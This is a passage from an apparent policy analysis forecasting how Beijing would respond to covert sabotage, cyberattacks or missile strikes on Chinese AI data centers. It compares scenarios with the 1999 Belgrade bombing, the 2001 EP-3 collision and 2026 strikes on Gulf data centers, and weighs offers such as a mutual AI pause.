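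Stokes says only that large-scale retaliation "might not" follow. That is reasonable for one intrusion that delays a Chinese laboratory by a few weeks, but much less convincing for a campaign that sets back China's whole program.

### A strike on Chinese-owned computing abroad

Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf are the closest real case. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, cite reports from 3 March 2026 that drones had hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. On 5 March, American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran, in what Moffet and Travers describe as a response.

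Iran then widened its threats. According to Georgia Tech, an Iranian news agency called major technology companies' data centers and other sites in the region "enemy technology infrastructure" ten days after the first attack. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guard issued a target list naming dozens of facilities run by Microsoft, Google and other American firms.

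Both sides had thus hit data centers within days of each other. But American and Israeli forces were already bombing Iran and might have attacked the Tehran sites anyway. Since the war had already started, no government had to decide whether to go to war over the loss of a data center.

The Revolutionary Guard justified its strikes by saying that the Amazon sites supported enemy military and intelligence work. Contributors to Just Security, an online forum on law and security, knew of no public reports that any government in the war had used Gulf data centers to store data or run AI. TechRadar later wrote that the strikes had knocked American military capabilities offline, but gave no details. A country that bombed a Chinese-owned site could make the same claim as Iran, and Beijing would find it hard to disprove without opening the site's records. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*,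 published in Global Times, already rejects this kind of justification. It warns that the global digital order will collapse once any country's supercomputers, power grids or communications hubs can count as a "strategic threat".

Belgrade is a closer comparison for China than the Gulf, because American bombs hit Chinese property on foreign soil while the two countries were at peace. A deliberate strike on a Chinese company's data center abroad would be similar in location but differ in intent, so China's response would be a fairly good test of the skeptic's claim that intent matters. Beijing's reaction might be milder, though, because a company building lacks an embassy's legal protection and symbolic importance. Yugoslavia was also NATO's enemy in 1999, whereas a neutral host government would have its own complaint about the attack and might support China at the UN or press both sides to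 settle.

In the first days Beijing would probably call for a Security Council meeting, bring its citizens home, leave some American calls unanswered and suspend military talks. It would demand an apology, an investigation and compensation. Unlike in 1999, it would also want a promise that other Chinese sites would be safe. If Chinese staff died, the public could be as angry as in 1999, but Xi would probably confine that anger to the internet and a few supervised gatherings.

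The two governments could again settle on a payment that each described in its own way, perhaps with the host country as go-between. Over the following years, China would probably move its most important AI work home and look for ways to protect the sites it kept abroad. Confidence in this forecast is moderate if Washington can claim a mistake, but low if a president openly orders the strike, because China now has forces that could retaliate in the region and no past case shows whether it would use them.

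### A missile strike that kills people in China

On all four views, a deadly missile strike on a data center in China would probably lead to some form of retaliation. Leaders who had full control and followed Mao's maxim would strike back. Leaders under pressure from the public and the army would find it hard not to. China now has the weapons that Jiang wanted in 1999. The skeptic would call the restraint of 1999 irrelevant and point to Beijing's declaration in 1969 that a raid on its strategic sites would mean war. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the views draw on many of the same cases and none of those cases involved a missile strike on the Chinese interior.

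China's forces would go on alert within hours, while videos of the fire spread. Its leaders might use force before making any demand. They could easily defend retaliation against a similar target as proportionate, and in the Gulf such retaliation apparently took two days. Balents sees no reason why adversaries who strike data centers abroad would spare those in the United States. A cyberattack on American networks or a ban on rare earth exports could come even sooner, while China's leaders were still deciding whether to fire missiles.

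Chinese leaders would also have strong reasons to limit their response. Delaney notes that nuclear deterrence has so far prevented any major direct conflict between nuclear-armed rivals. A single reprisal followed by a pause would fit China's past conduct, though American officials might misread the pause.

Beijing would probably first demand an end to the strikes, then an apology and some guarantee for the future. The authorities would organize public mourning and might forbid marches. If they permitted large marches, that would be a sign that Xi did not intend to back down. A settlement would look more like a ceasefire than the compensation deal of December 1999, and the two governments would probably need a third country to arrange it.

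In the long run China would want better air defenses, dispersed computing sites and more weapons able to reach the United States. Its officers might also reopen the debate over using nuclear weapons first. We have moderate confidence that China would respond with force or a destructive cyberattack. We have low confidence in predictions of how large the response would be or when it would come, and even less in predictions of whether the fighting would stop after one exchange.

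### The four cases compared

| | Covert sabotage | Public cyberattack | Strike on a Chinese-owned site abroad | Deadly missile strike in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First days | Silence while engineers and security officials investigate | Condemnation and selected evidence | Security Council meeting, unanswered calls, suspended military talks | Military alert; possibly force before any demand |
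| Demands | An end to the attacks, in private | An explanation, punishment and an end to the attacks | Apology, investigation, compensation and safety for other sites | An end to the strikes, then an apology and guarantees |
| Protest management | None needed | Anger online, no crowds | Mostly online, perhaps a few supervised gatherings | Official mourning; large marches only as a signal of resolve |
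| Possible settlement | Tacit | An accident both sides can cite, or the dispute fades | A payment that each side describes differently | A ceasefire through a third country |
| Delayed response | Secrecy, better defenses, covert reprisals | The same, with less reliance on foreign technology | AI work moves home; more protection for sites abroad | New weapons, air defenses and dispersed computing |
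| Most useful view | Control from the top, with weapons later | Control from the top, with some public pressure | Control from the top, unless intent changes everything | The skeptic's |
| Confidence | Moderate for the first weeks, then low | Moderate if nobody is hurt, otherwise low | Moderate if Washington claims a mistake, otherwise low | Moderate that China would retaliate, low on how |

### Why an attacker might have to strike again

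The two governments only had to agree on words, money and the return of people and property in 1999 and 2001, because the bombing and the collision were already over. A strike on an AI program would only delay it, so the main dispute would remain unresolved.

Rough modelling suggests that even extensive attacks on computing would delay a country's AI development by only about one to five years. If the attack came in the last year before the country would have built superintelligence, the delay was three years or less in every modelled scenario. The country can shorten the delay by installing new chips, giving the surviving ones to its leading laboratory and finding training methods that need fewer chips. Concentrating the surviving chips in that laboratory could by itself cancel much of the delay.

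These figures depend on uncertain forecasts of chip supply and of how far AI will speed up its own development, and they assume that the victim keeps racing. But a delay of several years would require attacks on dozens of sites, so a strike on one data center would risk a war for very little delay.

An attacker who wanted a lasting result would therefore have to attack again. The need for repeated attacks supports the skeptic's doubt that an apology and a payment could settle the matter.

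Beijing's behavior after the 2001 EP-3 collision is evidence against this pessimism, because it kept negotiating after Washington resumed surveillance flights. A Chinese government can evidently settle an incident while the practice that led to it continues.

But the flights destroyed nothing, so they resemble repeated hacking much more than repeated bombing. Beijing might put up with years of intrusions, as Washington does, and still treat a second missile strike as the start of a war.

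Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's theory of mutual sabotage works only if the victim backs down. Delaney, who mainly considers Chinese attacks on American projects, puts the chance that Washington would back down at about 60 percent. He multiplies this by a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, and a 60 percent chance that it would act on that fear. This gives roughly a one in four chance that Chinese threats or attacks would slow AI development by at least six months. These are personal estimates, and the first is hard to apply to Beijing, although Delaney thinks similar dynamics could apply with the roles reversed. One of his reasons for expecting Washington to back down is that American voters would rather avoid a nuclear war than dominate the world. Chinese leaders don't answer to voters, and they might fear looking weak more than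 American leaders would.

### What an attacker could offer instead of an apology

American apologies, or statements close to apologies, let Jiang show the Chinese public that Washington had given way. A president who had ordered a strike and still defended it could offer only a partial apology. He could say he was sorry for the deaths without expressing regret for the attack, much as the United States, in its letter of April 2001, offered sympathy to Wang Wei's family without accepting blame for the collision. He could also pay the victims' families without admitting liability, as Washington did in August 1999.

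These gestures would probably help less than they did in 1999. Apologies that came with a defense of the air war did not satisfy Beijing then, and the new president would be defending the very attack that killed the people he was mourning.

Chinese leaders would probably care more about the next attack than about the wording of a letter. A promise not to strike again would help them most, but an attacker would be reluctant to give one while China could rebuild. Washington could make the promise conditional on limits to China's AI program, but many Chinese people would see accepting those limits under threat of more missiles as surrender.

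Limits on both countries would be easier to defend than limits on China alone. Delaney argues that a state worried enough to sabotage a rival's AI project would probably also agree to restrain its own, and that sabotaging the rival while racing ahead would probably provoke escalation. Washington would therefore have to halt its own most advanced training when it asked China to halt. Xi could then present the outcome as an agreement between equals. Each side would need a way to verify the other's compliance, but Chinese officials would be unlikely to welcome inspectors from the country that had just bombed China. Inspectors from a third country might be more acceptable.

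Mueller also considers how a state developing AGI could persuade its rivals not to attack by offering them benefits such as greater transparency or shared technology. An attacker could offer similar benefits afterwards, but some would defeat the purpose of the attack. American chips would be valuable compensation for a ruined data center, and China could use them to restart the program that Washington had tried to stop.

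Washington could propose a joint pause much more easily before an attack than after one, because it would not have to compensate for any deaths and Xi could agree without seeming to yield to force.
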